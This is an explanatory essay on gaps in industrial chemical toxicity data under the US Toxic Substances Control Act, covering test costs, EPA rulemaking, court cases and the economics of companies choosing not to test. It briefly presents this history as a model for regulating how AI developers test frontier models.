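# Chemical toxicity data gaps, the "no data, no market" reforms, and their use as a model for testing AI

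## How industrial chemicals reach the market and what a data gap is

Most industrial chemicals, the substances in plastics, paints, fuels, solvents and cleaning products, came onto the American market without basic toxicity tests. Regulators and scholars use the term "data gap" for the absence of test results needed to judge whether a chemical harms people or the environment. The main American statute on industrial chemicals is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. Congress declared in it that those who make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing adequate data on their effects, and much of the later argument has been about how to get them to do so.

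People who write rules for artificial intelligence study chemical regulation because AI developers, like chemical manufacturers, know their products better than regulators do and may have reasons not to test them. Lawmakers have tried to fix this problem for chemicals for five decades, and there is a record of how their attempts turned out. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a cyberattack.

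### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm, such as causing cancer or killing fish. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people or wildlife, by what route and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure.

Suppose a plant makes a very poisonous liquid in a sealed reactor and converts all of it into a harmless plastic without opening the system. The hazard is high, but the risk is small as long as the seals hold, because almost nobody is exposed to the liquid. Chemical firms call such a substance a closed-system intermediate. In *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), EPA allowed a reduced set of tests for such a chemical only if every American manufacturer and importer of it met the definition. The condition makes sense because a single plant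 handling the liquid in open vats would raise the risk, even though the hazard would be the same.

Exposure is often hard to measure, so regulators use the quantity produced as a rough proxy. In the United States, a chemical counts as high production volume if firms make or import at least a million pounds of it a year. Most testing programmes have started with these chemicals. Quantities and uses change over time, so a chemical that posed little risk when it was introduced may pose more later.

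Toxicologists say that the dose makes the poison, and on that assumption a laboratory can give animals large doses and work downward to a level with no effect. But Krimsky (2017) notes in *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* that some chemicals that interfere with hormones have effects at low doses that do not appear at intermediate or high ones, so a standard high-dose study can miss them.

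### What the basic tests cover

The usual standard for identifying a data gap is the Screening Information Data Set (SIDS). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on it in 1990 as the minimum needed for a first look at a high-volume chemical. Each of its six parts requires different laboratory work. *Determining the Adequacy of Existing Data* (EPA, 1999) describes an adequate study of each kind, and EPA (2026) lists average prices for comparable studies, though it compiled them for pesticide makers.

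| Part of the set | What the laboratory does | Average price of one study (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity | Gives small groups of rats, usually five to a dose, a single dose and watches them for 14 days | $5,700 (by mouth) |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | Doses animals for 28 or 90 days, then examines blood, organs and tissue | $225,100 (90 days, rodents, by mouth) |
| Mutagenicity | Looks for altered genes and damaged chromosomes in bacteria, cultured cells or live animals | $7,600 (bacteria); $41,000 (chromosomes in cultured cells) |
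| Reproductive and developmental toxicity | Doses parent animals and counts pregnancies, live births and malformed young | $560,400 (fertility over several generations); $166,800 (development, rats) |
| Ecotoxicity | Exposes fish, water fleas and algae in tanks; the water flea test takes 48 hours | $18,200; $27,700; $20,600 |
| Environmental fate | Measures how readily microbes break the substance down, along with properties such as its solubility in water | $12,300 (breakdown); about $53,800 (five physical properties) |

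The right-hand column adds up to about $1.1 million for one chemical, which is an upper figure for a typical case. The OECD lets a firm skip the separate fertility study if an adequate 90-day study already exists and shows no effect on the reproductive organs, which lowers the total to roughly $580,000. It also accepts a combined study that screens for repeated-dose, reproductive and developmental effects, which presumably costs even less. Firms can often estimate the remaining items, such as breakdown in sunlight, by calculation.

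Published cost estimates for "basic testing" vary widely because they cover different tests. In its paperwork estimates for TSCA, EPA long assumed a battery of ten tests at about $1.66 million per chemical in 2014 dollars. Nearly half of that was for one study of the developing nervous system, which SIDS does not require. The agency later switched to seven simple tests, none of which involves a mammal, at $58,177 in 2018 dollars.

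Testing also takes time. The animal studies need weeks or months of dosing, plus time for preparation and analysis. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that tests on a new chemical may take more than a year. EPA assumes that a round of testing it has required will take one to two years.

A complete set of SIDS results is only a screen. The OECD's *Manual for Investigation of HPV Chemicals* does not require cancer studies or tests for skin irritation or skin allergy. Cancer studies were probably left out largely because of their cost. A full study in rats and mice costs about $2.3 million on EPA's list, twice as much as everything in the table together. The mutagenicity tests serve as a cheap warning sign, since many substances that damage genes also cause tumours. Regulators have less reason to look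 next at a chemical that passes all six parts, which is what the OECD designed the set to establish, but the chemical has not been shown to be safe.

### Three ways onto the market

Whether anyone runs these tests depends heavily on what the law presumes about an untested substance. Krimsky distinguishes between presuming a substance unsafe until its maker shows otherwise and presuming it safe until someone shows that it is not. American law presumes drugs and pesticides unsafe until shown otherwise, but has mostly presumed industrial chemicals safe.

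In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous ingredient, killed 107 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to supply scientific proof of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it added a requirement to prove that the drug works. Pesticide makers also have to submit toxicity studies before sale. A firm without the required data cannot sell its product. In *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*, Applegate and Baer (2006) draw on a 1984 National Academy of Sciences survey to argue that such licensing yields far more data than asking for information once a product is in use. Some of the difference may arise because firms expect to study drugs closely whatever the law requires, but it is large enough that the legal rule is probably a cause.

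TSCA requires only that a manufacturer notify EPA before producing a new chemical, meaning one that is not on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's official list of substances in commerce. The manufacturer must send this premanufacture notice at least 90 days before starting production and include the chemical's identity, expected volume, intended uses and likely exposures. It must also submit any health and safety data it already has, but it does not have to generate new data. EPA told GAO that most notices contain no test data of any type and that only about 15 percent include health or safety results.

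When a new chemical lacks test data, EPA staff predict its properties from those of similar chemicals that have been tested, which works only where such chemicals exist. The accuracy of these predictions varies. GAO describes a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries in which EPA's models predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to rainbow trout very well, but were wrong about the effect on algae growth in about a quarter of cases. EPA believes that its models err toward false alarms and are good enough to identify which chemicals need a closer look.

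Congress considered stricter rules before it passed the law. *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a 1977 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, traces the negotiations. In 1972 a Senate committee rejected an amendment that would have required EPA to certify, before marketing, that every new chemical had met testing requirements. The Senate instead passed a bill that required manufacturers to submit test results on nearly all new chemicals 90 days before commercial production. The House wanted screening only for substances that EPA had identified in advance as likely to be dangerous. The two chambers were deadlocked for years, and the law they finally passed kept the 90-day period but did not include a general duty to test.

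There is a reasonable case for the lighter rule. *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation* (Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg, 2000), written by lawyers who advise chemical companies, cites EPA's report that only half of the chemicals in premanufacture notices reach the market, and that few of those exceed 10,000 pounds a year. At that volume, a $1.1 million set of tests would add about $110 to each pound of the first year's output, compared with a little over a dollar for a chemical at the million-pound threshold. Requiring a full battery for every new substance would therefore stop many small products, some of them perhaps safer than what they would have replaced. The paper adds that in about 250 cases, where EPA's concerns went beyond what a negotiated order could settle, the manufacturer or importer suspended the review and did more testing. Notices can therefore lead to data when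 the regulator pushes, but 250 is a small share of the some 19,000 notices EPA had reviewed by 1994. Since amendments in 2016, EPA has also had to make a positive finding about each new chemical before it can enter commerce.

The third route involved no check. When EPA compiled the first Inventory, it listed about 62,000 substances already in commerce. TSCA let these original existing chemicals stay on sale without new tests unless EPA could justify requiring tests or show an unreasonable risk. By contrast, REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, later extended the duty to supply data to old substances as well.

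A chemical is "new" or "existing" depending on whether it is on EPA's Inventory. Once a manufacturer begins producing a new chemical, EPA adds it to the Inventory and it becomes an existing one. By 2005 about 20,000 substances had been added this way. Most of the notices had come without test data, so the number of poorly studied existing chemicals kept growing after 1976, under a law that Congress had passed to reduce it.

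### Untested, tested in secret and tested badly

A regulator who finds no data on a chemical in a public database cannot tell whether nobody tested it or somebody tested it and did not publish the results. Most surveys of the data gap, including EPA's, searched public databases. EPA acknowledged in its 2000 notice that further studies might exist, and it asked companies to send in unpublished ones.

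If nobody ran the test, the only way to fill the gap is to have someone run it, and the law has to specify who pays and what happens to a firm that refuses. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American advocacy group, observes in *Not That Innocent* that missing data hide which chemicals are harmless as well as which are harmful. A manufacturer who wants to replace a known poison therefore cannot tell which untested alternatives would be safer.

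When a company has test results but keeps them in its files, the remedy is disclosure, since more testing would waste money and animals. Disclosure doesn't help with a chemical that nobody has studied. Applegate and Baer blame the secrecy on contracts that forbid researchers to publish and on the overuse of claims to "confidential business information" status, which restricts what EPA may release. For most purposes, they write, "secret data might as well not exist." That is true for the public and rival manufacturers, but less true for the firm itself, which knows what it found and can be given legal duties based on that knowledge.

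Bad tests are the least visible of the three problems because the database entry looks complete. EPA's 1999 guidance gives examples of summaries the agency would reject. One reports a 1962 study of male rats that found a lethal dose of 700 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but it doesn't list the doses the rats received and has question marks in place of the name of the liquid that carried the chemical. Another describes a test in which every water flea died at every concentration. The test showed that the chemical was toxic to water fleas at those levels, but it could not determine the concentration that kills half of them, which was its purpose. The summary also omits the test method.

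The remedy for bad tests is a standard that combines agreed protocols, good laboratory practice, and a reviewer who can reject a study and require another. The reviewer also needs some judgment. EPA was willing to accept several flawed repeated-dose studies in place of one good one if they all indicated damage to the same organ at about the same dose, which avoids testing more animals. Too much leniency would let a firm claim to have filled the gap with whatever studies it already had, so EPA first screened each study for basics such as the species, the doses and a control group.

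## Why the 1976 act produced few tests

TSCA made manufacturers responsible for developing data on their chemicals, but it left EPA to start the process, usually one chemical at a time. A company had no duty to test an existing chemical until EPA issued a test rule, a regulation made after public notice and comment. GAO found that by 2005 EPA had issued test rules covering only 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on the Inventory. The low number resulted mostly from the wording of the original act and partly from EPA's own choices.

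### What EPA had to show before requiring a test

Under section 4 of the act, as it stood until 2016, EPA had to do the following:

1. Find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Alternatively, EPA could find that companies make it in substantial quantities and that many people are exposed to it or a lot of it reaches the environment.
2. Find that existing data are insufficient to determine or predict its effects.
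3. Find that testing is necessary to fill the gap.
4. Publish a proposed rule, consider the comments and issue a final rule.
5. If a company sued, show a federal appeals court that "substantial evidence" in the record supported the rule.

EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that finishing a rule could take 2 to 10 years. GAO's earlier audit, *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), reported an EPA estimate of 24 to 30 months and put EPA's cost at $68,500 to $234,000 per rule. Companies then paid for the tests the rule required.

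When nobody has studied a chemical, it is easy to show that data are insufficient but hard to show that the chemical may be dangerous. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, who calls this a catch-22 because EPA had to prove that a chemical was likely to be harmful before it could require the tests that would show whether it was. EPA also had little evidence of exposure and relied mostly on estimates, because TSCA did not require companies to report routinely how their chemicals were used.

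In 1986 EPA ordered tests under section 4 on 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use up entirely in making metal soaps and other industrial products. The Chemical Manufacturers Association and four companies sued. They argued that EPA could order tests only after showing that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not, which would have made the catch-22 complete. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Chief Judge Wald (1988) rejected that argument in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that some exposure occurs and that the chemical is toxic enough at that level to create an unreasonable risk. It could not rely on a hunch, but it could draw inferences from how factories handle the chemical, and even rare exposure could be enough.

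The evidence in the case shows how low this standard was. No consumer product contained the acid, so EPA relied on the chance that some of about 400 workers would spill it on their skin. The association paid for a survey to show that workers wore gloves, but a quarter of the companies that responded said skin contact occasionally happened. To show toxicity, EPA used animal studies that it admitted were flawed and that tested doses 10 to 30 times higher than it expected from a spill. It also cited the acid's structural similarity to valproic acid, which is known to harm embryos. Wald reasoned that if such evidence were not enough, EPA could do nothing until the government paid for better studies or outside researchers happened to publish some.

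So Lyndon's description is too strong for the law as the court read it in 1988, because EPA did not have to prove that harm was likely. But EPA would still have had trouble requiring tests of a chemical with no studies of its own and no well-studied relative, because it would have had little basis even for suspicion.

For such a chemical, EPA could still use the alternative finding on volume and exposure, which requires no evidence of toxicity. It did this for cumene, an industrial chemical. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, generally upheld the rule but rejected EPA's finding that cumene would reach water, according to ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), a case summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*. Three years earlier, the court had put another test rule on hold because EPA and the companies disagreed about whether use of the chemical it covered was rising or falling,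 as ELR's *Shell Chem. Co. v. EPA* (1987) describes. Congress had deliberately chosen a stricter standard of review than courts usually apply to regulations, and a disagreement like this one could stop a rule.

Even when EPA won in court, the process was slow. A committee of government scientists recommended 2-ethylhexanoic acid for testing in May 1984, and EPA received the last results in June 1988. The process took four years for three kinds of study on one chemical. The lawsuit did not add to the delay, because the court had refused to suspend the rule while it considered the case.

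To get chemicals tested more quickly, EPA began negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies in 1979. In 1984 a federal court in New York held that the agency could not use them in place of rules for chemicals that the committee had singled out. EPA then created a more formal kind of agreement, which companies could still decline to sign but which EPA believed it could enforce once they had. Testing under these agreements usually began in less than a year, and by 2005 they covered about 60 chemicals.

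### New chemicals and the 90-day clock

Under section 5, which covers new chemicals, a company could start production after the 90-day review period, with or without test data, unless EPA had stepped in. EPA could not use section 5 to order tests, but it could restrict or block production until the company supplied results. To do that, it had to make findings much like those in section 4, again for each chemical separately.

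EPA therefore depended on predictions from chemical structure. Members of the European Union already required some tests before a new chemical could be sold. In a comparison completed in 1993, EPA made predictions for 144 chemicals from the kind of information an American notice would contain, and the two sides checked them against the European test results. Predictions of whether a chemical breaks down in the environment were right for 93 percent of the chemicals, but predictions of vapour pressure were right for only 63 percent and predictions of boiling point for 50 percent. Vapour pressure affects how much of a liquid evaporates into the air that workers breathe.

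GAO gives an example of a wrong prediction by EPA. In 1990 a company notified the agency of a chemical called dialkyldialkoxysilane. EPA suspected that it could damage the liver and lungs, but expected little exposure and imposed no controls. EPA learned of its mistake only because another company happened to submit a notice for the same chemical a year later, before the first company had begun production, and included test results. The tests showed a vapour pressure 100 times higher than EPA had predicted. EPA then found an unreasonable risk and proposed controls on new uses. By EPA's figures, a vapour pressure test cost about $1,800 to $2,500.

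Companies produced data when they could not start manufacturing without it. For about 2 percent of the new chemicals it reviewed, EPA barred manufacture until the company had done the necessary testing. According to the agency, these cases accounted for 80 percent of all the test data it obtained through new-chemical reviews. EPA chose these chemicals because they needed testing, so the figure overstates how much data per chemical a general requirement would have added, but it does suggest that companies were able to test when they had to.

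### The cheap test that Congress left out

Cost can't fully explain why the other notices contained so little. The biochemist Bruce Ames developed the quick bacterial test for gene damage in the 1970s. According to Creager's history, TSCA's supporters saw this and similar tests as a way to screen every chemical for a possible cancer risk. Chemical companies were already using the Ames test on their own potential products.

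The first draft of the bill, written in 1970 by staff at the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised President Nixon, required companies to show that new chemicals met EPA's test standards before selling them. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce removed this requirement before the bill went to Congress in 1971. When senators tried to restore it, the chemical industry's trade association testified that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000. The delay and cost were a serious objection to animal studies, but not to a test on bacteria. Industry representatives worked out the details of the final law with Congress, and it passed in 1976 without requiring even the bacterial test.

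EPA tried to make up for some of the act's weakness on testing when it designed the form for premanufacture notices. In 1979 it proposed to reject notices that lacked required information. A Dow Chemical executive, speaking for the trade association, objected that the act did not say manufacturers would perform particular tests. By 1982 EPA had reduced its test protocols to informal guidelines.

The effect was visible by 1983, when Michael Gough of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, told a Senate hearing that only 17 percent of notices reported any data on gene damage. The simplest test cost $1,000 to $2,000, and Gough did not think cost was the reason. In 1977 the legal scholar Kevin Gaynor had suggested a better explanation, which was that the standard for a test rule was low enough that a bad result in an Ames test might lead EPA to require much more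 expensive studies. A company that ran the test also had to submit the result with its notice. A good result brought the company little benefit, since it could start production without testing.

The 17 percent figure has other possible explanations. Some companies may have run the test and dropped the chemicals that failed, and others may have kept their results private. Creager cites a finding that about 7 percent of marketed drugs test positive for gene damage, compared with 20 percent of commercial chemicals. The scientists who reported this difference attribute it to early screening by drug companies. This is weak evidence because drugs and industrial chemicals differ in many ways, but it fits the view that chemical companies did less screening or acted on the results less often.

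### The asbestos ban and the burden on EPA

Section 6 let EPA restrict or ban a chemical but set a higher standard. EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. TSCA did not define "unreasonable risk", but it required EPA to consider the benefits of each use, available substitutes and economic effects as well as the danger. EPA then had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection.

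Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer, was the main test of this power. EPA began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether the agency discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back to EPA.

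Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, did not dispute that asbestos is dangerous, but objected that EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation and one with no asbestos manufacture. The court said EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked out the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban. It also wanted EPA to consider the harm that substitutes might do, since some of them cause cancer too. And it criticised EPA for counting lives saved over only 13 years, then using uncounted later benefits to justify the most expensive parts of the rule. The ban on asbestos pipe, for example, would have cost $43 million to $76 million for each life counted.

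Some of the court's criticism was fair, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and EPA had weakened its own case by stopping the count so early. But the method the court laid down was very demanding for a chemical with many uses. GAO pointed out that EPA would have to analyse each use or product separately, and there could be a hundred or more. EPA officials told GAO that after this decision the agency would most likely not attempt another comprehensive ban under section 6. Rothschild (2024) writes that the original act was long considered a dead letter as a result.

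By 1994, almost 18 years after TSCA passed, EPA had issued regulations to control nine chemicals. Four were new chemicals used in metalworking fluids, and five were existing chemicals: asbestos, dioxin, hexavalent chromium, chlorofluorocarbons and PCBs. Congress had ordered EPA to regulate PCBs. A 2005 GAO review found that EPA had completed no further action against an existing chemical under section 6 since 1990. The burden of proof was one reason. Another was that EPA read the act as giving preference to other laws, such as those on clean air and workplace safety, and passed most of the risks it found to the offices and agencies that administered them.

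A manufacturer benefits from missing data when EPA bears such a heavy burden. If EPA has to weigh a chemical's harm against the cost of restricting it, and nobody has measured the harm, the company can still document the cost and the chemical stays on sale. Existing chemicals did not need approval, so a company could not gain it by testing them. A company that did test had to report results to EPA immediately if they indicated a substantial risk, but it generally had no duty to submit good results.

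But the burden on EPA also limited how much bad test results could hurt a company. EPA concluded from test results that 2-ethylhexanoic acid was dangerous but took no regulatory action, because officials did not consider the risk high enough to be unreasonable. They made the same decision about cyclohexanone, although it had harmed the embryos and fetuses of laboratory animals and more than 839,000 workers were exposed to it. A company with a bad test result therefore had fairly little to fear from section 6 itself, and more to fear from orders for further tests, restrictions on new chemicals, and the reactions of customers and courts.

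### The case for the original act

The industry's main defence was that letting chemicals enter the market at low cost encouraged innovation, and this argument has some merit. EPA had reviewed more than 20,000 new chemicals by 1994, and officials thought only about 2,000 had become significant products. If every company had tested before filing its notice, about nine in ten sets of tests would have been for chemicals that never became significant products. Canadian officials at the time put the cost of their country's tests at up to $130,000 per chemical. American manufacturers withdrew notices for 974 chemicals when EPA said it planned to require tests or controls, and officials said this often happened when the market for the chemical was uncertain.

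This argument supports delaying tests more than skipping them. Canada and Germany required more testing as production grew, which kept costs down for products made in small amounts. GAO suggested that Congress could also move the review from the start of manufacture to the start of marketing, so that chemicals never sold would not need tests. The concern about innovation hardly applies to a chemical that companies have made in large amounts for decades.

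Industry representatives also told GAO that EPA already had enough authority, because it could use section 8 to collect companies' existing data and then issue test rules where gaps remained. EPA replied, correctly, that making two sets of rules would be slow and expensive, but it also underused some of its powers. In 1988 it adopted a policy of seeking basic toxicity tests for new chemicals with planned production above 100,000 kilograms a year and substantial exposure or releases. Between October 1989 and March 1993 it received about 7,200 notices and issued 54 orders under this policy.

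In 1994 EPA had about $5.7 million for chemical testing. If it had spent all of that on test rules, it could have issued about 24 a year, even at the highest cost per rule it reported. It had issued 30 in almost 18 years. Those 30 rules covered 121 chemicals, about four each, so 24 rules a year might have covered nearly 100 chemicals. At that rate, EPA would still have needed more than 160 years to cover the roughly 16,000 existing chemicals it considered higher priority because of their structure and production levels.

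## Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

People who fall ill from a toxic product can sue its maker. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American courts were discouraging companies from testing, although fear of lawsuits might be expected to make them test even when EPA does not require it. A company could usually expect to win if it had never tested, and testing risked producing the best evidence against it.

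Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn a fact because knowing it would cause legal or commercial problems. Under the criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness, someone who strongly suspects a particular fact and deliberately avoids confirming it is as guilty as someone who knew. Strategic ignorance is different because a company can choose it without suspecting anything in particular, and often without breaking any law.

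Wagner's argument covers only questions that science can answer at a reasonable cost. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million at the doses people receive, a laboratory would need three million dosed animals and three million undosed ones. Nobody expects a manufacturer to do that. But manufacturers can run basic screening tests at a reasonable cost, and most had not published results even from those.

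### The argument step by step

Testing costs money, and the company that pays for it can't keep all of the benefit. If a test shows that a chemical is safe, every rival that makes the same chemical gets the same reassurance for free. Mary Lyndon's *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989) attributes the shortage of data partly to this kind of market failure. Toxicity data also tend to reveal a product's drawbacks, so a seller has little reason to pay for them. Lyndon argued that laws would produce more and better data if their drafters considered these incentives. The government could not fill the gap alone. By 1987 it had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years.

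A bad result can cost a firm far more than the test. It triggers legal duties that begin only when the firm has certain information. For example, the firm must report substantial risks to EPA, and workplace safety rules can require an employer to warn workers on the basis of a single statistically significant study. EPA may then demand more tests or restrict the product. If the firm keeps selling it, people who sue can use the study to seek punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless conduct.

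Even an inconclusive result can harm a manufacturer. Wagner describes how lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, multiplied after a 1979 study of patients suggested a link to birth defects. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1983. Scientists later agreed that the drug was at most a weak cause of birth defects.

A manufacturer gains little from tests that find its product safe. Consumers tend to assume products are safe whether or not anyone has tested them. Some states let a manufacturer escape liability if its testing matched the state of the art, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue. New Jersey's supreme court allowed this defence in a drug case in 1984 and rejected it in an asbestos case in 1986. A company whose testing falls slightly short gets no protection, and plaintiffs can use whatever its tests found against it.

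The argument depends most on the last premise, about causation. A victim has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. Many cancers appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes, so victims need scientific studies, and some courts insist on studies of exposed people. In one Michigan case, parents blamed a mosquito spray called Pratt 505K for their child's death from aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. The defence kept asking for studies showing that people exposed to the spray had a higher risk of the disease. The parents could not realistically produce any, and the jury found for the defendants. The spray may have been harmless, but the lack of studies would have protected the defendants even if it was not.

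Wagner concludes that ignorance is the rational choice for most makers of potentially toxic products. Career incentives add to the problem, because managers get credit for launching a product on time and have often moved to another job before anyone falls ill.

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) extends the argument from products to pollution. Wagner imagines a common pasture whose managers don't know whether it holds 12 cows or 120. The cows' owners know best, but they won't share what they know and they dispute everyone else's figures. The article adds that companies also spend money to discredit public research. If so, paying government scientists to do the tests would help less than one might expect.

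### A worked example

Suppose a company can earn 100 by selling a chemical. The chemical has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, in which case it does 200 worth of harm. A test costs 2 and always gives the right answer. If the test shows that the chemical is harmful, the company gives up sales worth 70 and the harm never happens. If the company doesn't test and the chemical is harmful, the victims recover the full 200 with probability 0.1.

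- Without the test, the company expects to earn 100 − (0.2 × 0.1 × 200) = 96.
- With the test, it expects to earn 100 − 2 − (0.2 × 70) = 84.

Society bears the whole harm regardless of who pays for it, so its net benefit is 100 − (0.2 × 200) = 60 without the test and 84 with it. The company gains 12 by not testing, and society loses 24.

The price of the test has little effect on this choice. Even if the test were free, the company would earn 86 by testing, still well below the 96 it earns by not testing. How often victims recover damages matters more. If they recover with probability *q*, selling an untested product reduces the company's earnings by 40*q* on average, while testing reduces them by 16, so testing is the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.4.

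| | Company earns if *q* = 0.1 | Company earns if *q* = 0.4 | Company earns if *q* = 1 | Society gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 96 | 84 | 60 | 60 |
| Test | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

### Which liability rules lead firms to test

When victims always recover damages, the company's earnings in the table are the same as society's. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in general terms in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes however careful it was, including harm it could have avoided by knowing more. It therefore gathers information whenever the information is worth more to society than it costs.

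Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's conclusion that the outcome then depends on the details of the rule. If the court considers only what the firm actually knew, a firm that has not tested is never at fault. In the example, it would earn 100 by not testing and would refuse even a free test. Wagner notes Shavell's finding that a firm under such a rule may turn down information however cheap it is.

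A court can instead ask what a reasonable firm would have found out. The firm then has a duty to test, and if it skips a worthwhile test, it has to pay for any harm that follows. If victims always recover damages, the firm again earns 60 without the test and 84 with it, so it tests. The duty should cover only tests that are worth their price, which in the example means any price up to 26. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite work by Kaplow and Shavell showing that a negligence rule can also make firms gather too much information, because a firm that meets the standard of care doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs.

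Wagner objects that Shavell's result for strict liability assumes victims can get the evidence they need from someone other than the manufacturer. The objection is serious because victims must also prove causation under a duty to test. If they recover only a tenth of the time, a company that doesn't test earns 96 under either strict liability or a duty to test, compared with 100 under a rule based only on what the company knew. The choice of rule therefore makes a difference of at most 4, while raising the probability of recovery from 0.1 to 1 reduces the earnings of a company that doesn't test by 36.

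In practice, liability for toxic chemicals is probably closer to negligence than to strict liability. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), courts typically apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a soft drink bottle, and negligence to design defects, which affect every unit. A chemical that causes cancer is much more like a design defect.

Victims also need a defendant with enough money to pay. Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, and A. H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, both went bankrupt because of the claims against them. In the example, a company that could pay at most 75 of the 200 would earn 85 by not testing, even if every victim won.

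Insurance can also discourage a company from investigating its risks. A company that investigates may learn that its risk is especially costly, whereas one that stays ignorant can buy insurance at a price that averages high and low risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when insurance is available, information can leave a company worse off under both strict liability and negligence. They also point out that insurers can raise premiums for companies with many claims, which preserves some of the incentive to investigate.

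### Objections to the argument

In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 US asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held that manufacturers must know what an expert would know about their products, and said that they had a duty to test them. Wagner accepts this but argues that, as courts applied the duty in the 1990s, a company could breach it and still win because, without the tests, the victim could not prove that the product had caused the harm.

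The duty to test has worked better when others did the science. A New York jury found that Eli Lilly and other makers of DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, should have tested it on pregnant mice. Those tests would have warned them that it could cause cancer. Wagner also accepts that the argument may not hold for harms that appear soon after exposure or for rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance. It applies best to common diseases that develop slowly, which is still a large category.

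The argument also depends on victims rarely winning compensation, and the figures Wagner cites suggest that they rarely do. In a 1991 survey of people with accidental injuries of all kinds, about 10 percent made any effort to obtain compensation and 2 percent filed a lawsuit. Illnesses with a hidden cause probably lead to even fewer claims. An American Law Institute study reported an estimate of 10,000 environmentally related cancer deaths a year, but awards of only $50 million from 1983 to 1986, or about $1,250 per death. Manufacturers may not have been at fault in many of those deaths, but even if they were at fault in only a tenth, payments would still average only about $12,500 for each of those deaths.

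But a few awards can be very large. In the example, testing would again be the better choice if victims recovered only a tenth of the time but won more than four times their losses. By 1992, asbestos manufacturers had faced more than 200,000 claims. Wagner also suggests that juries may accept weak evidence of causation when a company has neglected to test, which would make ignorance riskier than the formal rules imply.

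Another objection is that companies care about their reputations and customers value safety data. Monsanto had an extensive safety review in the early 1980s, and its chief executive said its testing programmes did not depend on regulators. But in 1993 it objected when EPA required two screening tests on several of its chemicals, at an estimated $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical, which suggests it had not already done them. Reputation probably matters more when the buyer is another company, which can demand data and has its own workers to protect.

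Companies have more reason to test a product before they have invested much in it. Later bans cost industry $165 million for plastic drinks bottles and $612 million for PCBs. In the example, a bad result costs the company 70 because it already has sales to lose. If it could switch to another chemical early on for less than 10, it would earn more by testing even with a recovery probability of only 0.1. This may explain why chemical companies ran the Ames test on potential products.

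Some of the best-known scandals do not fit the argument neatly, because the companies did research and hid the results. Asbestos companies funded animal studies in the 1930s under an agreement that let them keep the findings private. Robins tested the Dalkon Shield on baboons after it started selling the device. One of eight died, and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus, but the company never gave doctors the results. When Dow Corning released a study of silicone implants in four dogs, it left out the negative findings.

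Hiding results looks like a poor strategy in the example. A company that tested, hid a bad result and kept selling would earn 94 even if nobody found out, less than the 96 it would earn by not testing. If the risk of exposure raised the victims' chance of recovering damages to 0.5, it would earn only 78. Companies must therefore have had other reasons for doing research. A project coordinator at Robins wrote that the main purpose of the company's studies was to have very good results to publish.

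Wagner thinks widespread secret testing is unlikely because companies have seen others punished when caught with hidden studies and have learned not to do such studies. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it.

### Telling deliberate ignorance from cheap ignorance

A company may also skip a test because it costs money and nobody requires it. Cranor (2008) attributes the missing data to laws that act only after a product is on the market, and this explanation does not assume that any company fears the results. A missing test looks the same in a public database whether the company wanted to avoid the result or just the expense.

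If companies skip toxicity tests only to save money, they should be more willing to run cheap tests and to test products with large sales. Yet few notices to EPA included even the cheap Ames test. In the 1984 National Academy of Sciences survey, which Wagner also uses, 78 percent of chemicals produced at a million pounds a year or more had no toxicity information, as did 76 percent of those produced at less. So the cost of testing was probably not the main obstacle. But this doesn't prove that companies feared bad results, since they may have skipped even cheap tests because testing brought them no benefit.

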